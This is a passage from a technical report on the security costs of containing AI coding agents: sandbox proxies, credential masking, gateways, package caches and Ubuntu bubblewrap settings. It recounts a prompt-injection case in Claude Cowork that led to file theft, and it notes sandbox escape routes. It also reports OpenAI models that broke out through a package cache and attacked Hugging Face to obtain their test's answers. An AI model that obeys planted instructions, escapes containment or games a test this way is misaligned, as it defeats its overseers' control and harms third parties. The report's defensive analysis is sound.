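4. The npm program and the registry set up encryption between themselves, and the proxy passes the data along without reading it.

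The list of allowed domains starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks for permission when a command needs a domain that isn't on it. An administrator can make the proxy refuse all such domains instead. Without that setting, a user who turns on the mode that skips permission checks also gives commands access to every domain that isn't on the denied list.

The proxy has to rely on the site name that the command gives it. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use domain fronting, in which the encrypted request is for a different site from the one named to the proxy. This would be an escape from the sandbox, but it wouldn't give any other user or program new access.

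A proxy that only checks hostnames can connect wherever the developer's computer can, but this is of little use to a colleague on the same computer, who usually has internet access already. On a server whose firewall blocks the colleague's account but not the developer's, the colleague could use the proxy to get around the firewall. Claude Code's proxy makes this harder by requiring callers to authenticate, as Anthropic mentions in its explanation of why Git over SSH fails in the macOS sandbox.

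Claude Code users can replace its built-in proxy with their own, for example to record traffic. Claude Code's domain lists and approval prompts don't apply to traffic sent through the replacement, so the new proxy has to do all the filtering. A project's settings file can also make this change, unless an administrator requires the sandbox or someone has locked the sandbox's network settings. A developer who downloads a project should therefore check whether its settings name a different proxy.

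### Hostnames that lead back to the machine

The owner of a domain chooses which address its name resolves to, and can choose one on the caller's own machine. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. A sandboxed command could therefore have used the proxy to reach a service on the developer's computer, even on Linux, where the command cannot reach the host's loopback address directly. The proxy could reach that address, so it would have been a confused deputy.

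The proxy now looks up each allowed name and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses. These include loopback, the machine's other addresses, and 169.254.169.254, where cloud servers can request information about themselves, often including temporary credentials. The name localhost is exempt, so a user who adds it to the allowed list opens every port on the machine's loopback address to commands that use the proxy.

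The check still permits names that lead to a company's private network, because developers often need internal services. It also doesn't apply when the proxy forwards traffic to a corporate proxy, which looks up the names itself. A company that forwards traffic this way needs to block local addresses on the corporate proxy too.

The old behavior weakened the sandbox but added no exposure, because an uncontained agent could have connected to these services directly.

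### Allowed sites as a way out

Claude Cowork's proxy had to allow traffic to api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's service. An outside report showed how an attacker could use this permission to steal files. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination.

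Anthropic's engineers concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything a visitor can do there. This makes broad allowlist entries risky. Anthropic warns that allowing github.com can let data leak out, and Docker says the default allowlist for Docker Sandboxes, its agent product, includes \*.googleapis.com, which covers many services besides AI. Docker advises users to remove the entries they don't need.

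To fix the Cowork problem, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic's servers couldn't make this distinction because requests from Cowork look the same as requests from any other customer. However, because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, a program that gained full control of the machine might be able to bypass it.

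### Decrypting traffic

Programs use TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, to keep anyone between them and a website from reading or changing their traffic. The site proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organization whose signatures the program trusts. A decrypting proxy needs an authority of its own:

1. A command asks for a connection to a site.
2. The proxy creates a certificate in that site's name and signs it with its own key.
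3. The command accepts the certificate because someone has added the proxy's authority to the list it trusts.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, checks or changes it, and sends it to the real site over a second encrypted connection.
5. The proxy decrypts the site's response, encrypts it again and passes it to the command.

Claude Code has an experimental setting for decrypting traffic, but it only substitutes credentials and doesn't filter content. Users who want to inspect traffic have to run their own decrypting proxy and install its certificate in the sandbox. According to *Docker Sandboxes*, a guide from Varlock, which sells a competing tool, Docker's proxy decrypts only the connections to which it adds credentials. The proxy's certificate authority is already trusted inside each sandbox.

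A decrypting proxy can read every password and file that passes through it, and could alter a package before the agent installs it. Its signing key is even more sensitive, because someone who copied it could pose as any website to any program that trusts the proxy's certificate authority, if they could also intercept that program's connections.

How much a thief could do with the key depends on where the certificate is installed. If only the sandbox trusts it, the thief can impersonate websites only to the commands the agent runs. If the developer has added it to the trusted list for the whole computer, the thief can also impersonate websites, such as a bank's, to the developer's browser. A thief on the same Wi-Fi network could then read traffic that they could not have read before.

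The certificate should therefore stay inside the sandbox, and each installation should generate its own key. If a maker shipped the same key with every copy, any customer could extract it and use it to attack the others.

Decrypting traffic can also require a weaker sandbox. On macOS, some tools written in Go fail to verify certificates inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's remedy for people who run a decrypting proxy is a setting called enableWeakerNetworkIsolation.

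### The 2017 study of HTTPS interception

When a proxy decrypts a connection, the command can't check the real site's certificate. The proxy has to check it instead, and it has to use strong encryption for its own connection to the site. The user normally can't see whether it does either.

Durumeric and colleagues (2017) measured the problem in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, using nearly eight billion connections collected at three kinds of service. Each browser starts an encrypted connection with a characteristic set of options and identifies itself in the requests it sends. The researchers checked whether the options matched the named browser, since a mismatch means another program has probably intercepted the connection.

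| Service | Share of connections intercepted | Share of those that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox's update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular online shops | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, which delivers content for many websites | 10.9% (US connections) | 54% |

Devices on company networks made 62% of the connections they intercepted less secure, and 58% of all intercepted connections had severe weaknesses that could let someone else intercept them later. Many of the interceptors were security products, which people had often installed for protection.

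These figures come from antivirus programs and network devices, and they predate the proxies in today's agent sandboxes. A new version of TLS in 2018 also removed many of the weak options that the researchers had found. Today's proxies may do much better, but their makers' good intentions don't prove it. An owner can run one important test by having a sandboxed command connect to a test site with an invalid certificate. If the connection succeeds, the proxy isn't checking certificates properly.

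### Swapping a placeholder for a credential

Like SideKernel, Docker Sandboxes keeps real credentials outside the sandbox and has a proxy add them to requests. It runs each agent in its own small virtual machine and gives it a placeholder instead of the credential. Docker's *Architecture* breaks a request into these steps:

1. The agent prepares a request that contains the placeholder.
2. The request leaves the virtual machine and reaches a proxy on the host.
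3. The proxy checks whether the user's network rules allow the destination.
4. The proxy retrieves the matching credential on the host.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the credential and forwards the request.
6. The response returns to the agent through the proxy.

The agent can't leak the credential, but it can still use it, for example to delete work on GitHub if the token permits that.

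Other sandboxes on the same machine may also be able to use the credential. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a secret that a user stores for a service is available to every sandbox by default. If a developer stores a GitHub token for a private project, then opens a second sandbox to try unfamiliar code, that code can use the token too. Docker lets the developer prevent this by limiting the token to the first sandbox.

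The credential also needs a safe place on the host. Docker uses the operating system's password store. On a Linux server without one, it falls back to a file in a folder that only the user can open. Malware running as the user can read this file, whereas a password store may prompt the user before releasing a secret.

Docker can also run a command on the host to fetch a credential whenever the proxy needs it. If the command used a helper program in the project folder, the agent could replace that program, and Docker would run the replacement on the host with the developer's rights. To reduce the risk, Docker runs these commands from a new temporary folder and tells users to keep the helper and its settings where no sandbox can write to them.

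Some services include the original request in their error messages, which would return the real credential to the agent. For custom secrets, which users define themselves, Docker's proxy searches responses for the credential, including in several common encodings, and masks it. Docker warns that this can miss a credential, for example if a service splits it between two fields.

The same principle applies to SSH keys. Docker's *Isolation layers* says that Docker Sandboxes connects a sandbox by default to the SSH agent, a program on the host that holds the developer's private keys and signs requests with them. Some newer sandbox configurations have to request this connection. A process in the sandbox can't copy the keys, but it can ask the agent for signatures, so it may be able to log in to any server that accepts the developer's key and that the network rules allow. Turning the connection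 off is safer for developers who don't need it.

### When no destination is named

Claude Code offers a similar feature called masking. The user lists a credential, sandboxed commands receive a placeholder that changes with each session, and the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value in outgoing requests. The user can name the hosts that may receive the real value. If the user names none, the proxy makes the replacement in requests to every host on the sandbox's list of allowed domains.

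For example, a developer might mask a token for the npm registry and also allow access to GitHub's API and a public discussion forum. The table shows which sites could receive the real token from a sandboxed command, assuming the proxy enforces the list.

| Site | Token not masked | Masked, registry named | Masked, no host named |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm registry | yes | yes | yes |
| GitHub's API | yes | no | yes |
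| Public forum | yes | no | yes |
| Any site not on the list | no | no | no |

If the developer names no host, masking still keeps the token out of the command's logs and files, but it doesn't reduce the number of sites that can receive the token. If the placeholder ended up in a message to the forum, the proxy could replace it with the real token, which the forum's readers could then use. Any site the developer later allows for another purpose could also receive the token.

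Docker's settings are narrower. A GitHub token goes only to six GitHub-owned domains, and users must name the destinations for any custom secret they define. For custom secrets, the proxy replaces the placeholder only in request headers, which carry information such as login tokens, and not in the request body.

Claude Code prevents a downloaded project from changing where credentials go. It accepts masking rules only from the user or an administrator, and ignores any in the project's files. Masking gives the proxy permission to send a real credential somewhere, and a project's author shouldn't be able to grant that permission on the user's behalf.

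A setup mistake can either break authentication or expose the secret. If the user forgets to turn on decryption, the proxy can't insert the credential, so the server receives the placeholder and rejects the request, but the secret stays hidden. On Linux, users can mask part of a file by giving a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default skips the rule, and sandboxed commands can read the real file. Anthropic recommends blocking the file instead if the pattern might miss a secret.

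Programs that use Amazon's cloud service sign the contents of each request with a key, so a proxy can't just insert the real key. Claude Code's proxy instead recognizes a request signed with the placeholder and signs it again with the real key. Anyone who could send requests through the proxy would therefore share the developer's access to Amazon's cloud.

### Anthropic's Git proxy

Claude Code can also run in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers. The developer's GitHub token stays outside that machine, and every GitHub request goes through a separate Anthropic proxy. When the agent pushes code, Git sends the proxy a credential made for this purpose. The proxy verifies it, replaces it with the developer's real token and forwards the request to GitHub. GitHub should reject the agent's credential if someone uses it there directly, so a stolen copy is much less useful than the real token.

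This proxy also restricts what the agent can do with the token. It blocks the agent from deleting branches (separate lines of work in a project) and from pushing anything other than a branch. It allows GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session. It rejects requests written in GraphQL, a query language that GitHub supports, even if the developer supplies another token. Some ordinary GitHub commands fail as a result.

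The proxy doesn't limit which branches the agent can update. If a company automatically releases whatever reaches its main branch, a misled agent could send code to customers. Anthropic tells users to prevent this with GitHub's branch protection rules, which also apply to people and programs that don't use the proxy.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that a cloud session can access any repository the connected GitHub account can see. This probably doesn't contradict the limit on API requests, because the user chooses which of those repositories to attach. That choice doesn't change which repositories the proxy's token can reach. Connecting an account that can access only a few repositories would limit the damage if the proxy failed.

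A GitHub comment can also start other programs. For example, some companies run automation that deploys software when someone posts a certain comment. Claude can answer reviewers' comments under the developer's name, so Anthropic advises users to check for such automation before letting Claude reply. Otherwise, someone who is allowed to comment on the code but not to deploy it might be able to get Claude to trigger a deployment.

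The developer can store other keys with the cloud environment, and a proxy adds them to requests after the requests leave the virtual machine. Such a key works in every session in that environment, whoever started it, so if a company shares the environment, colleagues can use a key they can't read. This is still safer than putting the key in an environment variable, which every member's sessions can read.

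Adding a key can also widen network access for every session in the environment. Sessions can then reach most of the sites the user lists for the key, even if the environment's network settings would otherwise block those sites. An administrator who checks only the list of allowed domains would miss them.

### Gateways that serve a whole organization

A company can put one gateway, such as LiteLLM, between all its software and its model providers. Development teams use LiteLLM to send requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, according to Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV*.

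LiteLLM is a general-purpose gateway. Some companies may install it to control what their agents use or spend, but others want a convenient way to switch between models. Its security problems count as exposure added by containment only where a company installed it to restrict agents.

A gateway can remove provider keys from developers' computers, so someone who steals a laptop no longer gets a key. But it also gathers all the keys in one place, and whether this is worth doing depends largely on how well the company protects the gateway.

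In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM through the Trivy scanner. Companies installed the malicious versions themselves, so the attackers didn't have to break into each company's gateway. Companies whose systems installed new versions automatically were at greatest risk. The malicious versions were available for less than a day, so a rule to wait several days before installing an update would have protected these companies.

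The estimate of more than 2,500 affected organizations isn't a count of confirmed thefts, and it doesn't separate companies that used LiteLLM to control agents from the rest.

Trivy was itself a protective tool. A scanner like Trivy has to read a project's code, but it doesn't need permission to publish new versions. If a build process gives the scanner access to publishing credentials, anyone who alters the scanner can use them. The same is true of a program that scans an agent's work for dangerous code.

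Attackers have also exploited flaws in LiteLLM itself. On June 8, 2026, CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and gave US federal agencies two weeks to deal with it. The flaw could let an attacker run commands on the gateway's server and steal every provider key stored there. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* reports that CISA added an authentication flaw in LiteLLM to the list on September 2. Attacks on LiteLLM and on servers that provide tools to agents had involved stolen credentials and cryptocurrency mining.

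An attacker needs access to the computer to exploit the policy-file flaw in Claude Code or the service flaw in Claude Desktop, but can attack an internet-facing gateway from anywhere. Companies should therefore prioritize keeping gateways off the public internet and updating them promptly.

### Package caches

A package cache stores copies of software from public registries. When a computer requests a package, the cache sends its copy or fetches one from the registry. A company can make the cache an agent's only network path, so the agent can install software without general internet access. But the cache needs a connection to the registries, and a flaw in it may let the agent use that connection for something else.

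On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had reached the internet during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The only network path open to them was a package cache, JFrog's Artifactory, and they got through it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to obtain the test's answers. Other organizations were running Artifactory with the same flaws until JFrog fixed them.

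By the definition used for the other cases, this was an escape and not added exposure, because without containment the models would have had internet access from the start. But OpenAI would probably not have run such a test without isolation, because it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests and switched off the filters it uses in its products. Confidence in the isolation may therefore have contributed to the harm to Hugging Face.

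OpenAI's first statement didn't name the product. Fortune (2026) noted that Hugging Face's account had also mentioned only an unspecified cache, and argued that the public needed more details. Withholding the name before a fix existed would have been sensible, since publishing it would have shown attackers where to look. But without the name, other customers couldn't tell from these statements that they should restrict their own caches.

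JFrog announced a fix for all customers in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model*, published on July 27, 2026. Its cloud customers were already protected, but those who ran their own copies had to upgrade. JFrog later added that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. An organization without direct help from JFrog may have taken much longer.

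Customers soon had to upgrade again. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned in September that attackers were reportedly exploiting CVE-2026-82329 in Artifactory. The flaw affected every version before 7.161.20 in the newest line of releases, so an early 7.161 release installed in July would still have been vulnerable. On September 11, CISA added two more flaws from the advisory to its list of exploited flaws. JFrog's account of the OpenAI case gives no CVE numbers, so these may not be the flaws the models used.

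A company that relies on a cache to contain agents can run a separate copy for them, without access to the company's private packages or credentials. A firewall outside the cache can also allow it to connect only to the registries it needs. An agent that got through the cache would then still have to get past the firewall to reach the rest of the internet.

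## Operating-system protections relaxed so that a sandbox can run

On Linux, Codex and Claude Code both use bubblewrap to limit which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has by default blocked bubblewrap from using a kernel feature it needs. Running the agent's sandbox there may therefore require relaxing a protection that also guards the machine against other users and programs.

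### What bubblewrap needs from the kernel

Building a restricted environment normally takes administrator rights, because it means changing which folders and networks a process can see. User namespaces let an ordinary user do it. Bubblewrap works roughly as follows:

1. It creates a user namespace, inside which it has root's rights.
2. It uses those rights to build a private view of the file system, in which some folders are read-only or missing.
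3. It sets up a separate network namespace.
4. It gives up the rights and starts the agent's command.

A process in a user namespace has administrator rights only within that namespace. According to Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction*, Linux still checks access against the real user's permissions, so the process can't open a colleague's private files. But it can call parts of the kernel otherwise open only to administrators, such as the code for setting up network filters. Loutfi (2023), in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10*, points out that user namespaces can be dangerous even if they have no bugs themselves, because they expose bugs in this other code.

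In CVE-2026-23111, for example, a single wrong character in nf_tables, the kernel's packet filter, let an ordinary local account become root. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attacker could reach the flaw on a machine that had nf_tables and let ordinary users create user namespaces, as most desktops and many servers do by default. A remote attacker would first need a foothold on the machine. Ubuntu rated the flaw 7.8 (high). The fix removed the character.

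### Ubuntu's restriction

Linux distributions have long had a switch that turns user namespaces off for all ordinary users. Ubuntu considers the switch suitable only for emergencies, because it breaks desktop environments, container software and many other programs. Debian's *bubblewrap kernel requirements* explains that turning user namespaces off makes some attacks on the kernel harder, but it can make a machine less safe in one respect, because programs that protect themselves with a sandbox can no longer build one.

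Ubuntu 23.10 introduced a more selective restriction, which became the default in version 24.04. It uses AppArmor, a part of the kernel that applies a set of rules, called a profile, to individual programs. An ordinary program can fully use a user namespace only if its profile allows it. Writing a complete profile for every affected program wasn't practical, so Ubuntu gave many of them a profile that allows user namespaces and restricts nothing.

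Ubuntu restricts unprivileged user namespaces to keep malware and other untrusted programs away from the kernel code that those namespaces expose. Ubuntu stresses that the restriction doesn't stop kernel exploits directly. It doesn't affect an attacker who finds a flaw that is reachable without user namespaces.

### How many exploits need user namespaces

Loutfi cites a Google report, *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023), for the claim that 44% of exploits required user namespaces. The report doesn't contain this figure. Its only percentage is that 60% of the exploits submitted to Google's reward program in the previous year had used io_uring, a kernel feature for faster input and output. No whole number of exploits out of 42 rounds to 44%, so Loutfi's figure must come from a different count, perhaps from the spreadsheet of submissions that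 the report links to.

Even if the figure is right, it describes exploits that researchers wrote for a reward, and criminals may choose different flaws. It would also mean that more than half of the exploits worked without user namespaces.

Google has also paid more for exploits that work without user namespaces. Under one version of the rules for kernelCTF, the program's successor, Google added $20,000 to a base reward of $21,337 if an exploit for the latest long-term kernel worked without them. For another group of kernels, it halved the reward if the exploit used either user namespaces or io_uring. Google presumably paid almost twice as much because exploits that work without user namespaces are harder to write or more worrying. The restriction therefore probably removes many of the easier routes to root, but nobody seems to have published a reliable measure of how many.

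### Known limits of the restriction

In 2025 the security company Qualys disclosed three ways around Ubuntu's restrictions on unprivileged user namespaces. Each let a local attacker create a user namespace with full administrative rights inside it (Abbasi, 2025, *Qualys TRU Discovers Three Bypasses of Ubuntu Unprivileged User Namespace Restrictions*). The attacker would still have needed a kernel flaw to take over the machine. Ubuntu replied that these were not security vulnerabilities, because they gave an attacker no more than most other Linux distributions allow by default. The reply is fair about severity, but it also implies that the protection was easy to get around.

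Part of the problem was Ubuntu's own exemptions. If an exempt program can run any code its user chooses, the user can pass the exemption on to that code. BusyBox, a general-purpose shell included in standard Ubuntu installations, was one such program. Ubuntu now explains how administrators who don't need the profile that exempts it can remove that profile. LXD, a program for managing containers and virtual machines, creates another gap by turning the whole restriction off while it runs.

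AppArmor has also had flaws of its own. Qualys' *CrackArmor* (2026) reported nine, present since 2017, that could let a local user change security profiles, get around the user-namespace restriction and become root. *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* (Stanescu, 2026) adds that on a machine without running containers, the attacker also had to work through a privileged program. Qualys found that su, which switches between users, could serve this purpose, but only for someone whose account had a password. Ubuntu released kernel updates and a hardened version of su. AppArmor confines ordinary programs much as a sandbox confines an agent, and its flaws added to the system's exposure.

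Later versions of the protection may work better. In June 2026 researchers drew attention to a flaw in the kernel's traffic control code that let a local user become root. Stanescu (2026), in *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations*, lists Ubuntu 24.04 and 25.10 as affected, but in 26.04 AppArmor blocked the attack's path. Changing traffic control normally takes administrator rights, so the user-namespace restriction was probably involved, though Stanescu doesn't name it. If it was, an administrator who had turned it off would have lost this protection.

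### Why Ubuntu denied bubblewrap an exemption

Before introducing the restriction, Ubuntu's developers searched their software archive for programs that use user namespaces. They gave profiles to dozens of them, including Chrome, the Thunderbird mail program and Podman. But they decided against profiles for bubblewrap and two common system tools, unshare and setns, according to Launchpad's *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications*, the 2023 record of this work.

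These tools come with a standard Ubuntu desktop, and each can start any program in a new user namespace. A malicious program could have used one of them to start itself, so an exemption would have made the restriction almost useless. The developers repeated this reasoning about bubblewrap in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, the Launchpad record for Ubuntu 24.04.

The rule was hard to apply consistently. BusyBox, for example, can also start other programs in a user namespace, but the developers gave it a profile because they couldn't predict what people would use it for.

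Browser makers faced the same conflict before coding agents became common. Chromium's sandbox uses user namespaces to keep web pages away from the user's files. Ubuntu supplies a profile for the released version of Chrome in its usual folder, but copies that developers build themselves don't match the profile and can't start their sandbox. Chromium's documentation lists three remedies for these developers, which are also the main choices for an agent's sandbox.

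### Three remedies and who gains from each

The easiest option is to turn the restriction off for the whole machine. This does not give anyone root access by itself, but if the exposed kernel code has a flaw, any user or program, even a service account with few rights, could exploit it to become root.

An administrator can instead permit one named program. AppArmor usually recognizes a program by its location, so the exemption is safe only if an attacker can't put another program there. Chromium's example profile covers any file named "chrome" under the developer's build folder, and Chromium warns that an attacker who can create such a file gets around the protection. Malware running under the developer's account could do this. A profile for a file that only administrators can replace doesn't have this weakness.

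Any user can run bubblewrap and choose what it starts, so a safe location isn't enough. The AppArmor project therefore wrote a profile, bwrap-userns-restrict, that lets bubblewrap use the administrator-like rights to build the sandbox but denies them to the programs it starts. This largely answers Ubuntu's original objection. The profile also applies to other software that relies on bubblewrap, such as the application system Flatpak, so Ubuntu advises that only experienced administrators add it by hand.

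The remaining option is a setuid launcher, which runs with root's rights. It doesn't need an exemption and lets user namespaces stay closed to everyone else. Debian lists three bugs, from 2016, 2020 and 2026, that could give an ordinary user root access when bubblewrap ran this way. A future release of bubblewrap will not run as setuid.

| Remedy | Who gains access | What an attacker still needs |
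|---|---|---|
| Restriction off for the whole machine | every user and program | a flaw in the exposed kernel code |
| Unlimited exemption for bubblewrap | anyone who can run bubblewrap | a flaw in the exposed kernel code |
| Exemption for a file that users can replace | anyone who can replace the file | a flaw in the exposed kernel code |
| Bubblewrap with bwrap-userns-restrict | nobody, if the profile works | a flaw in the profile or in bubblewrap, usually plus one in the kernel |
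| Launcher with root's rights | nobody, if the launcher works | a flaw in the launcher |

Chromium calls its own root launcher the safest of the three remedies, while Debian discourages the same approach for bubblewrap. They can both be right because the two programs differ. Chromium's launcher serves one browser and comes with every Chrome installation, so a developer who already has Chrome adds no new privileged program by using it. Bubblewrap lets its caller choose the command and much of the environment, which gives an attacker more ways to exploit it. Chromium also acknowledges that its launcher provides a slightly weaker sandbox and requires root privileges.

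### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

OpenAI tells Codex users to install bubblewrap from their distribution. Where Ubuntu blocks bubblewrap, OpenAI prefers using the bwrap-userns-restrict AppArmor profile and treats turning off the restriction for the whole machine as a fallback. Ubuntu 25.04 already has the profile in place, but on 24.04 an administrator has to install an extra package, copy the profile and load it.

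In another version of the same page, OpenAI gave only the machine-wide switch. It described the command as enabling a setting and didn't mention that it turns off a protection for every program. In both versions, the command's effect lasts only until the computer restarts. A developer whose sandbox fails again after a restart may well make the change permanent, so machines where people followed the shorter instructions are worth checking.

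Anthropic tells Claude Code users on Ubuntu 24.04 and later to check whether the restriction is on and, if so, to add an AppArmor profile for bubblewrap. It doesn't suggest turning the restriction off for the whole machine. Anthropic says the profile applies to bubblewrap and not to the commands inside the sandbox, but this doesn't establish whether those commands can keep the rights that bubblewrap obtained. A command without a profile has no AppArmor limits of its own, so an administrator should confirm that the profile removes those rights, as bwrap-userns-restrict does. Ubuntu 25.04 already supplies bwrap-userns-restrict, and a second profile for bubblewrap could conflict with it.

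The location of bubblewrap also matters for Codex, which uses the first copy on the command search path. If there is none, Codex falls back to its own helper, which also needs user namespaces. A profile for Ubuntu's copy wouldn't cover a helper stored elsewhere. In *Comment 112 for bug 2046844*, Rainbolt advises developers who include bubblewrap in their products to install it in a fixed location with a profile. A portable application that users can unpack anywhere can't rely on this and may need the machine-wide switch, which Rainbolt urges developers to avoid if at all possible.

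Some people lack the administrator rights to change these settings. The Chromium project tells developers in this position to run their builds without a sandbox, but never to browse the open web that way. An agent's user may similarly have to choose between running the agent uncontained on a personal laptop and turning off the restriction for the whole machine. Turning it off is probably the lesser risk, as long as the owner installs kernel updates promptly. An uncontained agent can reach all the user's files in every session, whereas turning off the restriction helps only an attacker who is already on the machine and has a working kernel exploit. Many other Linux systems already run without this restriction.

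### Disposable machines and shared servers

OpenAI itself uses the machine-wide switch in its Codex action for GitHub, which lets a project run Codex as part of its automated builds. GitHub runs each of these jobs on a temporary virtual machine. If the AppArmor restriction is on, OpenAI's action turns it off during setup, because bubblewrap failed on newer GitHub machines with the restriction in place. The action does this only on machines that GitHub hosts, so companies that use their own have to configure them beforehand.

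The switch adds little risk on a machine that GitHub deletes after the job. There is no second user, nothing remains for later malware to exploit, and programs in the job can normally become root anyway through sudo, the command for running programs as administrator. But one of the action's safety options, drop-sudo, removes this ability before Codex runs. The exposed kernel code may then give a malicious program a way to regain root access, which it might use to steal the job's secrets, such as the OpenAI API key. The risk lasts only as long as the machine, but jobs that handle valuable secrets deserve more care.

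Ubuntu made a similar choice for its live system, which runs from a USB stick without being installed. Its developers turned the restriction off there in September 2025, after several desktop components had failed to start their sandboxes, according to Launchpad's *Cannot unshare userns in livecd*. A live session normally has one user and discards most changes when it ends.

If a company's own build machine stays in service between jobs, a protection relaxed for one project stays relaxed for every later job, including jobs that run code from people the project's developers have never met.

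The risk is greatest on a shared server. Suppose 200 people at a university have accounts on one machine, and the administrator turns the restriction off so that a single researcher can run an agent in a sandbox. Anyone who steals one of the 200 passwords can then try kernel exploits that the restriction would have blocked and, if one works, gain root access and read everyone's files. Between May and July 2026 alone, Ubuntu's blog covered four kernel flaws that could give a local user higher privileges, including the one in traffic control, though some of them may not depend on user namespaces. A safer choice is to use the bubblewrap profile or give the researcher a separate virtual machine.

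Software other than agents also leads to this choice. Ubuntu has a related setting that closes one of the 2025 bypasses, and in *Issues in Ubuntu 26.04*, a discussion on the Linux Containers forum, users argued about relaxing it for a whole server so that containers would work. One complained that running containers now meant accepting less security for the entire system. Another replied that the setting is off by default in every other distribution. Both are right, but the first compares the server with Ubuntu's defaults and the second compares it with a typical Linux machine.

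### A sandbox inside a container

Many developers run an agent in a container and want to use bubblewrap to restrict the agent's commands further. This often fails because the container doesn't grant the permissions bubblewrap needs. Developers then have to weaken one of the two layers.

In an unprivileged container, bubblewrap can't set up a fresh copy of /proc, a special folder where Linux shows information about running processes. Claude Code's enableWeakerNestedSandbox setting makes the sandbox use the container's existing /proc instead. Sandboxed commands can then see information about the container's other processes that a fresh copy would hide. This may include the options used to start a program, which sometimes contain passwords.

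Anthropic warns that the setting "considerably weakens security" and says users should turn it on only if the outer container already provides the isolation they need. It is reasonable in a container that holds one project and no valuable credentials, but would be a poor choice in one that also runs a database with its password on the command line.

The alternative is to weaken the container by starting it in Docker's privileged mode, which removes most of the limits between the container and the host. Bubblewrap should then work normally, but anything in the container that runs outside bubblewrap, including Claude Code's own file tools and helper programs, has a much easier route to the host. Weakening the inner sandbox is usually better because it keeps the damage within the container. A user who needs two strong layers can run the agent in a virtual machine and use bubblewrap inside it.

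Two layers also protect less than they seem to if both depend on the same kernel. Stanescu warns that the traffic control flaw might let an attacker become root on the host and also escape from a container. A flaw like that could defeat both the container and bubblewrap.

Sandboxes can also be nested unintentionally. If an agent opens Chromium to test a website, the browser tries to create its own sandbox inside the agent's. The bubblewrap profile that protects the host may deny the browser the permissions it needs to do this. A developer might then start the browser without its sandbox, leaving only the agent's sandbox to contain a hostile web page.

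### Claude Code's other compatibility settings

Claude Code has several more settings that give up some isolation so that particular tools will work.

| Setting | What it makes possible | What sandboxed commands can then do |
|---|---|---|
| allowAppleEvents | opening files and controlling applications on macOS | start other applications outside the sandbox |
| allowAllUnixSockets | starting Windows programs from Linux on a Windows computer | connect to every Unix socket their user can access |
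| excludedCommands | tools that can't run in the sandbox, such as Docker | nothing new directly, but matching commands run outside the sandbox with the developer's full access |

Anthropic acknowledges that the allowAppleEvents setting removes the sandbox's control over where code runs. macOS still asks for the user's consent before a command can send instructions to another running application, but it doesn't ask before a command launches a new one.

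When Claude Code runs in WSL2 on Windows, its sandbox may allow more than the user expects, even without a special setting. Linux commands in WSL2 can use a Unix socket to start Windows programs. Without Claude Code's optional socket filter, a sandboxed command may therefore be able to start a Windows program that bubblewrap doesn't restrict.

An excludedCommands pattern is dangerous when it covers too much. If a developer exempts a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script inside the sandbox and then run it outside. Exempting Docker Compose creates the same problem because it starts containers according to a project file that the agent can edit.

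Unlike Ubuntu's machine-wide switch, these settings mostly give access back only to the agent. A downloaded project can't turn on allowAppleEvents, but its settings file can turn on some of the other settings that weaken the sandbox, unless an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory.

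## Measuring what a containment measure adds and removes

An owner may know what a sandbox takes from an agent and what it gives to other actors, and still not know whether to install it. To decide, the owner has to express both in the same unit, and the natural one is expected harm. For each kind of access, multiply the chance that someone misuses it in a given year by the damage this would do:

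- net benefit = Σ (chance × damage) over the access the agent loses − Σ (chance × damage) over the access other actors gain

Suppose a developer estimates a 2% yearly chance that an uncontained agent will leak a client's files, at a cost of $10,000. A sandbox that prevents the leak is worth $200 a year. If the sandbox also installs a privileged service, and an attack through that service would cost $50,000, it remains worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of such an attack is below 0.4%.

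The arithmetic is easy, but the figures are invented. Nobody seems to have published reliable figures for what a containment measure adds or for what it removes. Researchers have instead measured things that are easier to observe.

### The attack surface metric

Manadhata and Wing (2005), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, proposed measuring how open a system is to attack, instead of counting its bugs or vulnerability reports. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, replaced that report with a fuller method. They include three kinds of resource that an attacker can use to send data into a system or get data out:

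- **Methods:** the program's functions that receive data from outside or send data out.
- **Channels:** the connections it opens, such as network sockets and named pipes.
- **Data items:** stored data, such as files, that both the program and the attacker can use.

Each resource counts for its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to reach it. For a method, damage potential depends on the rights it runs with, and effort depends on the access an attacker must first obtain. The attack surface consists of three sums, one for each kind of resource:

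- attack surface = ⟨Σ damage/effort over methods, Σ damage/effort over channels, Σ damage/effort over data items⟩

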